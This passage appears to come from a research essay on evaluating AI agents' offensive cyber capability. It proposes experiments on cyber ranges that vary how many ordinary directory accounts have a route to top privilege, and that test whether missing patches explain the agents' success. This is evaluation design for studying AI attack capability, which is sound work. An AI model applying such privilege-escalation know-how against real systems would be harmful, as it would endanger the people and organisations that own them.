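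Permissions seem the most promising subject for the next experiment, because the share of accounts with a route to top privilege varies so much between real directories. An evaluator could save two copies of a range that differ only in their group memberships, and start each run from a randomly chosen ordinary account. In one copy, 50% of ordinary accounts would have such a route, and in the other, 2%. Agents would presumably do worse in the second copy. It would be more interesting to compare how often they succeed from accounts that do have a route, since agents in the second copy would have fewer alternatives if their first idea failed.

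The effect of patching would be easier to test, using a range that already exists. Zorz reports that Zero Energy's software was patched to a level from before September 2026. AISI could install the later updates on a copy, leave everything else unchanged, and run the same models again. If the models still succeeded every time, missing patches would be unlikely to explain their success.
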